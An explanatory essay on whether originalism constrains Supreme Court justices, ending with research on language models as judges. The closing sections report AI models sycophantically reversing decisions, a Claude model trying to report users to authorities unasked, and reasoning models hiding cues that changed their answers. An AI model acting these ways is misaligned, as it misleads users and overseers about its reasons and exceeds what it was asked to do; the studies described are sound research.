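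*Some Realism About Originalism* recounts that in the same dissent, Kagan cited the records of the Constitutional Convention, the ratification debates and the *Federalist* to argue that the founders set no significant limit on Congress's power to delegate policy to agencies. She was answering a historical argument by Gorsuch, and a justice who treats history as one source among several can cite it without contradicting herself. But a conservative could reasonably ask when she would let such evidence rule out a result she wanted.

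Eskridge and colleagues argue that the text does not constrain the results, because textualists disagree about the rules of their method, not just how to apply them. Conservatives also accuse each other of false textualism. In *Bostock*, Alito compared Gorsuch's majority opinion to a pirate ship sailing under a textualist flag.

Two cases from 2023 show that such disagreements give judges an opportunity to be selective but don't prove that they are. In *Sackett v. EPA*, the Court limited the Clean Water Act to wetlands with a continuous surface connection to a larger body of water. Kavanaugh and the three liberals objected that Congress had expressly included "adjacent" wetlands in 1977. The justices divided mostly along party lines. *Bittner v. United States* concerned a fine of up to $10,000 for "any violation" of the duty to report foreign bank accounts. The maximum fine for one faulty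 report covering fifty accounts is $10,000 if violations are counted by report, or $500,000 if they are counted by account. The Court chose the lower figure by 5–4. Ketanji Brown Jackson joined four conservatives in the majority, while Barrett and Thomas dissented with Kagan and Sotomayor.

To show that textualists are selective for political reasons, a researcher would need to find the same justice using a rule of interpretation when it helps the justice's side and dropping it when it does not.

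### Living constitutionalists

Living constitutionalists can draw on text, history, precedent and present values, so they have more room than originalists to pick a source that suits them. In the 100-case example, suppose judges could also choose a third source that favoured each side half the time, independently of the other two. Judges who always chose the most convenient source would then be 75 points apart instead of 50.

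Liberals' respect for precedent also seems to vary. The three liberal justices in *Dobbs* objected to overruling *Roe*, but Fallon expects that many liberals would like the Court to overrule *Citizens United* and would justify it with Stevens's argument about the founding era. *Some Realism About Originalism* describes how, after most historians had dismissed originalism for years, some began to file historical briefs in the hope of a "liberal originalism". Historians can reject originalism and still correct a court that gets the past wrong, but it would be selective to do so only when the correction helps one side.

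Fallon thinks nonoriginalists can avoid the charge of hypocrisy because they never promised to put original meaning first, but they must still explain why they follow one source and not another. He did not count how often liberal justices change methods, so his study cannot show that originalists are more selective. For the question of constraint, hypocrisy matters less than the choice itself, because a judge who openly picks among several sources is as free as one who does the same while claiming to follow only one.

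### A rule for choosing

A judge could answer the charge of selectivity by saying in advance when she will follow precedent instead of original meaning, and following that rule no matter who benefits. Fallon discusses several attempts at such a rule, and the table lists what each leaves unsettled.

| Proposed rule | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Thomas: do not follow a "demonstrably erroneous" precedent | If the text permits the earlier reading, courts "may (but need not)" keep it |
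| Kavanaugh: ask whether the precedent is egregiously wrong, has done serious harm, and has led people to rely on it | Judges must decide how to weigh the three answers |
| Alito in *Dobbs*: consider the nature of the error, the quality of the reasoning, workability and other factors | The dissenters looked at the same precedents and assessed them very differently |
| Randy Kozel, a law professor: ignore whether the precedent was correct | Five justices could entrench a mistaken reading, and no originalist justice has endorsed the rule |

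A more mechanical rule would leave less to judgment, but a rule strict enough to bind a judge may one day require something she finds intolerable. A judge who promised never to overrule a decision more than 25 years old would have kept *Roe* in 2022, when it was 49 years old, but she would also have kept *Plessy* in 1954, when it was 58. Scalia faced the same difficulty with flogging. If a judge makes an exception, she has to explain why it is the only one. Baude has suggested that the problem of precedent may have no general solution.

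Fallon considers selectivity defensible if the justices openly accept both original meaning and precedent as legitimate grounds for a decision, and explain in each case why they follow one rather than the other. They could still presume strongly in favour of original meaning. When they choose between the two, he would have them consider the stability of the law, people's reliance on it, the justice of the result, and how to divide power fairly between past lawmakers and present judges. They might also have to compromise to form a majority. He calls this a matter of role morality, meaning the moral duties that come with a justice's job.

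Fallon's proposal would probably make opinions more honest, but it would do little to narrow the ideological gap. He expects that where the law leaves a choice, conservatives will usually think conservative decisions are morally best, and liberals will think the same of liberal ones.

According to Fallon, every originalist who has served on the Supreme Court has applied originalism selectively, though Thomas comes closest to consistency. In 1995 Thomas joined an opinion that applied strict scrutiny to federal affirmative action and relied on *Bolling v. Sharpe* (1954), a precedent with little basis in the original meaning of the clause it interpreted. In 2022 he wrote that *Bolling* had relied on the wrong clause, but that another clause might support the same rule. By then, originalist scholars had argued for that alternative. Thomas did not set out his rule about erroneous precedents until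 2019, so he did not break it in 1995. But Fallon suspects a wider pattern in which originalists wait to reconsider a precedent whose result they like until history seems likely to support that result.

A stated rule would make such suspicions easier to test. Researchers could give the rule and the briefs to lawyers who did not know the outcome and ask them which method the justice should use. They could then count how often she departed from the rule and which side the departures helped. The study of 52 opinions by self-described originalists found that they used their method inconsistently, but without a stated rule it is hard to tell whether a switch was unprincipled or an exception the justice would have made for either side.

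## Decisions that went against a judge's expected preferences

A justice who drops her method whenever it favours the other side will rarely reach a result she dislikes. Defenders of originalism and textualism therefore cite cases in which well-known conservatives followed a method to results that conservatives did not want. Such a case is evidence of constraint only if something other than the vote shows what the justice wanted.

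### Scalia, flag burning and criminal defendants

In *Texas v. Johnson* (1989), the Court ruled 5–4 that Texas could not punish Gregory Lee Johnson for burning an American flag at a protest during the 1984 Republican convention, because the state was punishing him for his message. Scalia joined the majority, and often said in later years that he would have jailed flag burners if he were king. His dislike of flag burning was probably real, though he had some reason to publicize it because it made him look principled.

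John Paul Stevens, who usually voted with the liberals, dissented. He was a Navy veteran and wrote with feeling about the flag, so he may have voted for the result he wanted even though it went against his expected side.

The flag case is better evidence that the law constrained Scalia than that originalism did. William Brennan's majority opinion relied on modern free speech precedents and did not try to find the original meaning of the First Amendment.

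*Kyllo v. United States* (2001) is more closely connected to Scalia's method. Federal agents had pointed a thermal imager at Danny Kyllo's house from the street and detected heat from lamps used to grow marijuana. Scalia wrote for a 5–4 majority that this was a search. He reasoned that people should keep at least as much privacy in their homes as they had when the states adopted the Fourth Amendment, when officers would have had to go inside to learn such things. Thomas and three liberals joined him, while Stevens dissented with three conservatives. Scalia, a conservative, ruled for a marijuana grower, though a conservative who cares about private property might also want to keep the police from scanning houses.

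Michael Crawford, the defendant in *Crawford v. Washington* (2004), had stabbed a man who he said had tried to rape his wife. His wife did not testify, but prosecutors played the jury her recorded statement to the police. A 1980 precedent allowed judges to admit such statements if they seemed reliable. Scalia looked at English trials such as that of Sir Walter Raleigh, whose accuser never had to face him in court. He concluded that the Sixth Amendment generally bars statements like this one unless the defendant has had a chance to question the witness.

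All nine justices agreed that Crawford should win, though Rehnquist and O'Connor would have kept the old test, so the vote alone is weak evidence about whether method constrained them. The new rule was harder for prosecutors to meet. In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), Scalia wrote for a 5–4 majority that applied it to laboratory reports on illegal drugs. Thomas and three liberals joined him, while Stephen Breyer, a liberal, dissented with three conservatives.

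### Marijuana, tribal land and sex discrimination

In *Gonzales v. Raich*, the Court ruled 6–3 against seriously ill patients who used locally grown medical marijuana. Thomas argued in dissent that "commerce" originally meant trade, and that nobody had sold this marijuana or taken it across a state line. Conservatives tend to favour both strict drug laws and limits on federal power, which conflicted in this case, so it is unclear whether the result he argued for was unwelcome to him. Scalia, the Court's other originalist, voted for the federal government.

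Two justices who were not originalists provide clearer examples, because they stated their preferences publicly. O'Connor wrote in her dissent that she would have voted against California's marijuana initiative, but she sided with the patients because she thought Congress was intruding on the states. Stevens wrote the majority opinion against the patients, although he said in a speech that summer that he agreed with California's voters. He relied on precedents such as a 1942 decision that let Congress limit how much wheat a farmer grew for his own use, which fits Strauss's view that precedent restrains judges. Stevens may still have liked the principle behind his ruling, since many laws that liberals support depend on broad federal power over the economy.

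A liberal example from 2026 is much weaker. Dorsey's *June 30 Supreme Court Update* reports that Ketanji Brown Jackson agreed that B.P.J. should lose her claim under Title IX, the federal law against sex discrimination in education. B.P.J., a transgender girl challenging West Virginia's rules on school sports, had conceded that "sex" in the statute meant sex assigned at birth. Jackson's vote therefore depended on that concession, and she wanted to leave the word's meaning open for later cases.

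Neil Gorsuch wrote the opinions in the two best-known textualist examples. One is *McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020). Oklahoma had convicted Jimcy McGirt, a member of the Seminole Nation, of sex crimes against a child. He argued that only the federal government could prosecute him because the crimes took place on the Creek reservation. Gorsuch and the four liberal justices agreed, holding that Congress had promised the land by treaty and had never passed a law ending the reservation, even though Oklahoma had long acted as if it had. Thomas dissented, and Oklahoma's Republican leaders strongly opposed the result. But Gorsuch had sided with tribes before, so his vote could reflect either a close reading of the treaties or sympathy for the tribes.

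In *Bostock*, Gorsuch reasoned that an employer who fires a man for being attracted to men, but keeps a woman who is attracted to men, treats the man worse because of his sex. In *Textualism as an Equality Practice?*, Eyer uses both rulings as examples of textualism protecting disfavoured groups. She cautions that only a "formalistic" version, which sticks closely to the words, is likely to constrain judges, and that even that version can't resolve every case.

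### The 2026 tariff ruling

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president "regulate" the "importation" of foreign goods during a national emergency. Donald Trump used it to impose tariffs on imports from almost every country. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the act does not authorize tariffs. According to *Reason*, the decision was the Court's first full ruling on one of Trump's second-term policies. John Roberts, Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett voted with the three liberals, and Brett Kavanaugh dissented with Thomas and Samuel Alito.

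Both sides had respectable textual arguments. Elena Kagan pointed out that the act combines nine verbs with eleven kinds of transaction, which makes 99 possible actions, and that none of the 98 besides the one in dispute raises revenue. Kavanaugh replied that the majority's reading would let a president block all imports from China but not charge a one-dollar tariff on them. He added that a court had upheld Richard Nixon's 1971 tariffs under the same words in an earlier statute.

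The case also tested whether conservative justices would apply the major questions doctrine to a president of their own party, and Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett did. The three dissenters had joined earlier decisions that used the doctrine, but Kavanaugh wrote that Congress had spoken clearly enough in this case and that the Court had never applied the doctrine to foreign affairs. Gorsuch also accused the liberals of inconsistency, since they had read broad statutes generously when the Biden administration wanted to cancel student debt or require vaccinations. Kagan answered that she had used the same method each time, and that it sometimes favours the executive and sometimes does not because statutes differ.

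Even the textualists in the majority disagreed about method. Gorsuch would require Congress to grant major powers expressly. Barrett would accept less obvious clues in the context and wrote that his version of the doctrine was "in significant tension with textualism".

The votes of Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett are the most informative, because the other six justices voted along expected party lines. However, many conservatives favour free trade. E&E News' *Supreme Court wields doctrine that killed Obama climate rule against Trump tariffs* also reports Gorsuch's warning that a ruling for Trump could have let a later Democratic president impose tariffs on petrol-fuelled vehicles to fight climate change. A conservative who shared that concern could have welcomed the decision.

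### The 2026 birthright citizenship ruling

The Fourteenth Amendment makes citizens of all persons born in the United States "and subject to the jurisdiction thereof". Trump ordered officials not to treat children as citizens if their mothers were in the country unlawfully or temporarily and their fathers were neither citizens nor permanent residents. Four days apart, Bloomberg Government's *Trump Birthright Citizenship View Rests on Originalism, Not Vibes* (2026) argued that originalism supported the order, and Feldman (2026), in *How Originalism Will Save Birthright Citizenship*, argued that it would defeat the order.

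The justices also disagreed about the history. In *Trump v. Barbara* (2026), Roberts, joined by Barrett and the three liberals, wrote that the order was unconstitutional. He concluded that the amendment had adopted the English common-law rule, under which anyone born in a country belonged to it, with narrow exceptions such as diplomats' children. The Court had read it the same way in 1898. Thomas, joined by Gorsuch, argued that the clause originally covered only children whose parents had made the country their permanent home. Alito thought the clause excluded children who also owed duties to a foreign government.

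Kavanaugh voted against the order because it violated a federal statute, but he considered it constitutional. He argued that large-scale illegal immigration was a new development and that courts may recognize new exceptions if they resemble the old ones. The vote was therefore 6–3 on the order and 5–4 on the Constitution, and whether Kavanaugh voted against his expected side depends on which count a researcher uses. He said in a footnote that he was not expressing a view on policy, so his preference is unknown.

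Just Security's *Counting the Votes in the Supreme Court's Birthright Citizenship Decision* argues that all four justices who rejected the constitutional ruling abandoned original public meaning. It says that none of them offered another definition of "jurisdiction" and that each relied instead on what the framers intended or would have intended. But it acknowledges that the majority did not rely on the words alone either, since the text does not obviously contain an exception for diplomats' children.

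The article also finds the justices less divided than the 5–4 count suggests. On its reading, the test Thomas and Gorsuch proposed would still grant citizenship to most children whose mothers were in the country unlawfully, because their families live there permanently. Gorsuch wrote that he doubted the order was lawful as applied to such families.

Barrett's vote is some evidence that originalist justices do not simply follow the president who appointed them, though she wrote no opinion and her views on immigration policy are not public. It is weaker evidence that originalism settled the question, because she, Thomas and Gorsuch all profess the method but reached opposite results from the same history, as Scalia and Thomas did in the marijuana case. A justice's reading of the history can still lead her to vote against her politics, even if the history also allows another reading.

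### Conservatives who voted for defendants

People remember cases like these because they are surprising, so the list is weak evidence of how often they happen. Rachel Barkow instead reviewed all the criminal cases that the Supreme Court decided after argument from the 1994 term to the 2003 term. Rappaport's *Originalism and Ideology* quotes her finding that the Court's five conservatives disagreed among themselves in 55 cases that did not involve the death penalty.

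| Justice | Votes for the defendant | Share of the 55 cases |
|---|---|---|
| O'Connor | 24 | 44% |
| Kennedy | 24 | 44% |
| Scalia | 24 | 44% |
| Thomas | 18 | 33% |
| Rehnquist | 14 | 25% |

Scalia had a more conservative reputation than O'Connor or Anthony Kennedy but voted for defendants just as often. The totals alone do not show that originalism was the reason, because O'Connor and Kennedy voted for defendants as often without relying on it. Scalia and Thomas must also have disagreed in at least six of the cases. The share of votes for defendants would probably be lower across all criminal cases, since Barkow's 55 cases exclude those where the conservatives voted together for the government.

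Barkow's more significant finding is that in several of the most important constitutional decisions, the originalists sided with the defendant and the more pragmatic conservatives with the government. In *Apprendi v. New Jersey* (2000), for example, Scalia and Thomas joined three liberals in holding that a jury, not a judge, must find any fact (other than a previous conviction) that raises a sentence above the legal maximum. O'Connor, Kennedy and Rehnquist dissented with Breyer. If the justices had voted only on their sympathy for defendants, O'Connor and Kennedy would have been more likely than Scalia and Thomas to join the liberals. The original meaning of the right to a jury explains the votes better.

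Rappaport, who is sympathetic to originalism, thinks justices generally vote on ideology when they care about the outcome, but will follow a legal view they are strongly committed to. Barkow's results fit this, but they cover only one area of law, in which Scalia and Thomas believed the founders had protected defendants more than the precedents did.

### How much a surprising vote should count

Suppose a constrained judge decides against her expected preferences in 20% of divided cases, and an unconstrained judge does so in 5%, perhaps because her views are unusual on some issues. Suppose also that a reader thinks a particular judge has a 20% chance of being constrained, as if she were drawn at random from 20 constrained judges and 80 unconstrained ones.

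The reader picks one of the judge's divided cases at random and finds an unwelcome result. Of the judges in the group, 4 of the 20 constrained ones and 4 of the 80 unconstrained ones would have produced such a result. Half of those eight judges are constrained, so the reader's belief that this judge is constrained should rise from 20% to 50%.

The table shows what other evidence should do to the same starting belief, if the cases are independent of each other.

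| What the reader learns | Chance if constrained | Chance if unconstrained | New belief that she is constrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| One case, picked at random, was unwelcome | 20% | 5% | 50% |
| At least one of twenty was unwelcome | 99% | 64% | 28% |
| Exactly one of twenty | 6% | 38% | 4% |
| Exactly two of twenty | 14% | 19% | 15% |
| Exactly three of twenty | 21% | 6% | 46% |
| Exactly four of twenty | 22% | 1% | 80% |

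An admirer who searches twenty of a judge's cases for one decision against the judge's expected preferences will probably find one even if the judge is unconstrained. The example should therefore raise a reader's belief that the judge is constrained only to 28%. If the reader then learns that the other nineteen decisions all matched those preferences, that belief should fall to 4%.

Three unwelcome results in twenty should raise belief in constraint to 46%, slightly less than the single random case did, because the seventeen welcome results count against constraint. For the same reason, a mistake about the judge's preferences can change the estimate a lot. If the judge actually liked one of the three results, as Gorsuch may have in *McGirt*, only two were unwelcome, and the belief should fall to 15%.

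The answer also depends on the assumption that unconstrained judges reach apparently unwelcome results 5% of the time. If their rate were 20%, the same as for constrained judges, no number of examples would help distinguish the two groups. O'Connor's and Kennedy's votes for defendants suggest that the true rate could be fairly high in criminal law, but in Stone's famous constitutional cases only about 2% of votes were unexpected.

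The tariff and citizenship rulings came from two of the 59 cases the Court heard in its 2025–26 term, according to Bomboy (2026) in *The Supreme Court in Review*. To use that term as evidence, a researcher would have to record each justice's likely preference before the decisions came out, then count both the expected and the surprising votes in all the divided cases.

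## Whether a stated method changes a language model's decisions

Surprising votes are hard to interpret because nobody knows how the justice would have voted under another method. A researcher can make that comparison with a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, by giving it a case and one method, then starting a new conversation with the same case and a different method. The first answer doesn't carry over to the new conversation, so a consistent difference between the answers must come from the instruction.

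### Two Supreme Court cases under four instructions

Coan and Surden tested whether a stated method changes a model's decisions in 2024, using OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. They told each model that it was a Supreme Court justice and asked for three-page opinions on the questions in *Dobbs* and *Students for Fair Admissions*, using the law as it stood on 1 June 2022, before the Court had decided either case. They used four prompts. The first named no method, and the second called for the liberal living constitutionalism of Brennan and Marshall. The third called for original public meaning without explaining it. The fourth did the same but added that original meaning is often unclear, and that a judge should then consider precedent, moral reasoning and similar factors.

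The two models gave the same answers to all eight prompts.

| Instruction | Are all bans on elective abortion before viability unconstitutional? | May universities consider race in admissions? |
|---|---|---|
| No method | Yes | Yes |
| Liberal living constitutionalism | Yes | Yes |
| Originalism, short description | No | No |
| Originalism, long description | Yes | No |

The method clearly affected the outcomes, but so did the way the prompt described it. Under the long prompt, an original meaning counted as settled only if at least 75% of the public at the time would have recognized it. Solum, whose work the prompt cited, had suggested a threshold somewhere between 60% and 90%, so Coan and Surden had to pick a number. A judge who is 60% sure what the Equal Protection Clause meant also has to decide whether that is enough. Coan and Surden conclude that using a model does not remove human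 judgment from constitutional cases but moves much of it into the prompt.

If the prompt leaves a choice open, the model makes it without telling the user. Coan and Surden also asked whether the Third Amendment, which restricts the housing of soldiers in private homes, would allow the governor of Colorado to stay in someone's house without permission. The two models gave opposite answers because only one took "soldier" literally.

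According to Coan and Surden, most scholars think that the original meaning of the Fourteenth Amendment permits affirmative action in university admissions, yet both models, when answering as originalists, decided that it does not. Coan and Surden suggest that the models had learned from their training data to associate originalism with conservative politics. If so, the word "originalist" may have influenced which side the models took, and not just which sources they consulted. The models may also have learned from that data how the Court ruled.

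Coan and Surden present the exercise as an illustration, not a robust experiment, which would need hundreds or thousands of runs and the parties' briefs. They report in their results that both models rejected the precedent on admissions under the long prompt, but contradict this in their discussion by saying that the models followed precedent on both questions.

Coan and Surden then gave the models standard counterarguments. For example, the living constitutionalist model's prompt pointed out that the Constitution does not mention abortion and that many states banned it in 1868. Both models reversed their decisions in all eight cases, so the method did little to hold them to their first answers. Coan and Surden attribute the reversals to sycophancy, the tendency of language models to give answers that users seem to want. The request to "rewrite your decision" may have encouraged it.

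### Advocacy and rewording

Newer models change their decisions less readily. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) used fifteen cases that had divided appeal judges in the United States, England and Wales, or Ireland. Each model first decided a case from the facts and the legal question alone, then received an argument for the other side. In one version, the prompt also included the model's earlier answer. The table shows how often four of the models changed their decisions.

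| Model | Argument only | Argument and its own earlier answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 17% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11% | 55% |
| Qwen3-8B, a small open model | 72% | 78% |

The last column is closer to what Coan and Surden did. Claude changed its answer far more often when the argument came as a reply to that answer, which Suttle and Lillis also attribute to sycophancy.

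Courts hear both sides, so Suttle and Lillis also had models argue against each other. Because they assigned the advocates to sides at random, each should win about half the time if the judge ignores the quality of the advocacy. With the large Claude, Gemini and GPT models as judges, the stronger advocate won between 66% and 79% of the time in the most unequal pairings. This is not necessarily a fault, since a judge should be open to a good argument. But no interpretive method makes the result depend on who speaks first, and reversing the order of the two sides changed the winner in 11% to 18% of trials with these judges and in 58% with the least stable of the smaller models.

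Small changes in wording can also affect a model's decisions. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can find the ordinary meaning of words, which is what textualists ask judges to look for. One example came from a real dispute over whether an insurance policy for "landscaping" covered a contractor who had installed an in-ground trampoline. They gave fifteen models 138 insurance scenarios, each phrased in nine ways. Some phrasings differed trivially, such as using "no or yes" instead of "yes or no", while others asked whether the model agreed that the policy did not cover the loss.

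The models gave the same answer under all nine phrasings in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario. This exaggerates their inconsistency, because one phrasing contained a double negative that would confuse many people. Most of the models were also small or had little training beyond predicting text. GPT-4, the most capable of them, gave the same answer to at least seven of the nine phrasings in 125 of the 138 scenarios. *Speaking of Language* (2026) reports that state-of-the-art models are less sensitive to phrasing than smaller ones, though they still give some implausible answers.

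Someone who wants a particular result can exploit even slight instability in a model's answers. Purushothama and colleagues warn of "prompt shopping", in which a user rewords the question until the model gives the desired answer. A judge who did this would have as much freedom as one who picks between originalism and precedent case by case, and readers of her opinion would see only the last prompt she used.

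A stable model could still be a poor guide to ordinary meaning. After Purushothama and colleagues adjusted for GPT-4's bias towards one answer, its answers to the simplest phrasing matched the majority view of human participants in 83% of scenarios. Always answering that the policy covered the loss would have matched the majority in 61%. A larger project, described in Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges?*, used more than 800,000 queries to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude and found that the models do not yet interpret texts as people do.

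### Models as formalist judges

When the law is clear, models can follow it more closely than human judges do. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave GPT-4o the war crimes appeal that Spamann and Klöhn had given to 31 federal judges. GPT-4o responded strongly to precedent and not to sympathy, like the law students who took the same test and unlike the judges. Posner and Saran tried several prompts meant to make it decide more like a human judge, and none worked.

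Posner and his collaborators later repeated Klerman and Spamann's car accident experiment with GPT-5. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, a report of Posner's April 2026 lecture, the AI applied the governing rules with complete consistency and made no errors, unlike the human judges. Posner attributes this to models learning the "official story" of law, the formal reasoning in published opinions, without the motives and pressures behind real decisions. He doesn't see this as a clear advantage, and asked his audience whether they would want law students as judges.

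Neither experiment varied the model's method. Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, came closer by telling models either to follow the law or to do justice in cases where the two conflicted. They compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, across six experiments and about 50,000 decisions. The humans balanced law against justice. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded legal rules when told to decide by justice. Asking the models to consider sympathy for the parties, or to predict what a judge would do, made them only somewhat more flexible.

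This is the best evidence that an instruction about how to decide can control a model's decisions. It also suggests that results for models may not carry over to people. If a president could appoint judges who responded to "follow the law" as these models did, Scalia's promise would be much more plausible, at least when the law gives a clear answer.

### Clear rules and contested cases

In the car accident experiment, researchers could count a model's errors because they knew which answer the law required. Nobody knows the correct answer in the woman bartender's case. A model told to follow original meaning still faces the same choices a judge would. It might rule for Michigan every time, but that consistency would come from its training rather than from originalism.

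Models from different companies can each be consistent and still disagree almost completely. In *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, Rizner and Krzus (2025) asked five leading models whether someone should break a contract when she has a better offer and can fully compensate the other party. GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, while Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. Telling the models to act as an attorney shifted their advice in opposite directions. The same instruction can therefore affect every model's answers without bringing them closer together.

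A researcher testing whether a method constrains ideology in a model would have to vary both politics and method. She could tell the model in some runs that it is a conservative judge and in others that it is a liberal one, then measure the gap between the two sets of decisions with and without an instruction to be originalist. Coan and Surden varied the method but did not separately vary the politics, so their results cannot show whether originalism would narrow that gap.

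Running this test on a model would be far cheaper than recruiting 3,000 judges but would show less. A thousand runs of one model are more like one judge answering a thousand times than like a thousand judges. A model told to be conservative may also caricature how conservatives vote.

Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the newest test, reported in *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, on 110 Supreme Court cases, each with one majority opinion and one dissent. They asked ten models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, to predict how an unnamed justice would answer the main legal question in each case. The models received a profile of the justice's legal philosophy on fourteen scales, such as originalism against living constitutionalism and text against purpose. Other runs of the same models had compiled the profiles from the justice's earlier opinions.

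Without a profile, the models gave the majority's answer 91% of the time, probably because they had learned the outcomes in training. Each case appeared twice, once with the judge who wrote the majority opinion and once with the judge who wrote the dissent, so always giving the majority's answer would be right only half the time. Profiles raised average accuracy from 50% to 62%. Gemini 3.7 Flash did best with 71%, and Claude Opus 5 reached 65%. Accuracy on dissents rose from 9% to 41%, while accuracy on majority opinions fell somewhat.

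The models evidently used the profiles, since a merely confusing description would have left overall accuracy at 50%. But one of the fourteen scales runs from modern American conservatism to modern American liberalism. Without it, the profiles still produced a gain of about 10 points, but other scales also carry political information, such as the one on whether the law may treat groups differently to correct disadvantages. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that legal philosophy and political ideology are hard to separate, so their result has the same weakness as an ideal point estimated from an originalist's votes. The models were also predicting a justice's decision rather than making their own, and Katz and Zamir found that this distinction affects how models answer.

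### Rules written for AI systems

AI companies also write rules for their models, and these rules need interpreting. In constitutional AI, a training method that Anthropic developed, a model criticizes and revises its answers in light of written principles, and the company then trains it on the results. Some of the principles are as broad as clauses in the US Constitution, such as one that told the model to prefer the response that is "less risky for humanity in the long run". Nadeem, He and colleagues suggest in *Statutory Construction & Interpretation for AI* that this principle could explain why a Claude model sometimes tried to report users to the authorities for seriously immoral behaviour, although Anthropic had not explicitly told it to.

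*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) measured how often language models disagree about applying such rules. The study adapted 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic then used for Claude, and took real conversations between people and chatbots from a public collection called WildChat. Five open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families judged whether the chatbot's response complied with each rule. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For a rule requiring the response to show "a desire solely for humanity's benefit", at least one model disagreed in more than 85% of them.

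These figures make the models seem to disagree more than they do, because a single different answer among the five counts as disagreement. If each model independently departed from the usual answer only 13% of the time, the five would still disagree in about half of the conversations.

He and colleagues therefore also used entropy, which takes account of how evenly the models split:

Entropy = −Σ p log p

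Here p is the share of models giving each answer, and the formula sums over all the answers. With five models, a yes-or-no question and logarithms to base 2, entropy is 0 when all the models agree, 0.72 when they split 4–1 and 0.97 when they split 3–2.

They then took the five rules with the most disagreement and tested them on 5,000 conversations. Each model judged every response once with no guidance and once under each of twelve interpretive instructions. One instruction asked for a narrow reading, like textualism, and another for a broad reading based on purpose. Under a rule against harm, for example, a narrow reader might count only physical injury, while a broad reader might also count distress or damage to reputation. The other ten instructions came from more specific canons for reading statutes. When the narrow and broad readings led to opposite results, the models' answers without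 guidance usually matched the broad reading, though this varied by rule.

The models disagreed most, or nearly most, when they had no interpretive instruction. Of all the findings in these studies, this comes closest to showing that a shared method brings different decision-makers together, and it favours the originalists' general claim that judges who share a method should agree more. It doesn't favour textualism in particular, since several kinds of instruction reduced disagreement. Many of the instructions reduced disagreement about a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for the rule about humanity's benefit.

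He and colleagues chose the five rules because the models disagreed about them most, so agreement had plenty of room to improve. An unfamiliar canon might create disagreement about rules on which models already agree. Limiting the permitted ways of reading a rule can also increase entropy, although He and colleagues write that it cannot. Suppose a response complies with a rule under nine of ten interpretive strategies but not under the tenth, which gives an entropy of 0.47. If a company then permits only the tenth strategy and one of the other nine, entropy rises to 1. A court that narrows its methods can increase disagreement in the same way.

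Agreement also says nothing about whether the answer is right. Five models that approved every response would have an entropy of zero.

Developers can also rewrite the rule, much as an agency turns a vague statute into detailed regulations. In work by He and colleagues, a program revised unclear rules until one model reached more consistent judgments when using each of the twelve strategies in turn. They note that courts have precedent, appeals and legislative history to help with unclear rules, while constitutional AI has nothing comparable.

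Caputo suggests a different remedy in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), which compares training an AI system to follow principles with judging. Caputo draws on the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who thought a judge should choose the interpretation that fits past decisions and presents them in their best moral light. Caputo proposes ranking an AI system's principles, so that the higher ones guide the model when a lower one is unclear. People would develop the more specific rules by deliberating about particular cases, and language models could supply a wide variety of these cases.

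On this approach, decided cases would play part of the role that Strauss assigns to precedent. It would need to be a large part, because high-level principles tend to be abstract, and two of the rules that most divided He and colleagues' models were about equality and humanity's benefit. If models consult such principles to resolve doubts about a specific rule, they may only disagree about the principle instead, as Coan and Surden would predict. He and colleagues' design could test this by comparing how much models agree when given the ranked principles alone and when given decided cases as well.

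## Whether a language model's stated reasons explain its decisions

A language model told to decide as an originalist can write an opinion based on original meaning. The opinion alone does not show that original meaning produced the verdict, because a model, like a judge, can cite a principle that played no part in its decision. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what led to the answer. Nobody can fully observe how a model reaches its answer, so researchers look for cases in which its behaviour doesn't match its explanation.

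### Planting a cue

In the best-known test, introduced in 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models questions containing cues that should not have mattered, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The cues changed the models' answers, but the models did not mention them in their written reasoning (recounted in Young, *Lie to Me*, 2026).

Suppose a model answers B to a biology question. A researcher then asks the same question in a new conversation, adding that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model now answers C, the researcher reads its explanation, which is faithful if it mentions the professor and unfaithful if it gives only a biological argument for C.

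*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) used six kinds of cue to test two models that write out their reasoning before they answer. According to Young, when a cue changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cue only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time.

Young then tried similar cues on twelve models that anyone can download, using 498 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. The table covers the five cues that consisted of added text.

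| What the prompt claimed | Answers that changed to match | Share whose reasoning acknowledged the cue |
|---|---|---|
| The model had chosen this answer before | 650 | 36% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 54% |
| Data attached to the question gives this answer | 1,531 | 70% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 78% |
| Someone took this answer from a confidential key | 3,232 | 79% |

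These figures depend heavily on what counts as acknowledging a cue. For the table, Young used a Claude model to assess whether the reasoning relied on the cue, and this method counted 54% of the professor cases as acknowledged. A second method, which first searched for phrases such as "the professor said", counted 97%. Reasoning can mention the professor and still present the answer as independently reached, much as a judge can cite a source that did not persuade her.

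Some of the answers may also have changed by chance. Young counted a cue as influential whenever the model switched to the answer the cue suggested. Moving that answer to the top of the list, without adding any text, produced 186 switches, so the cue may not have caused all of the 650 switches in the first row.

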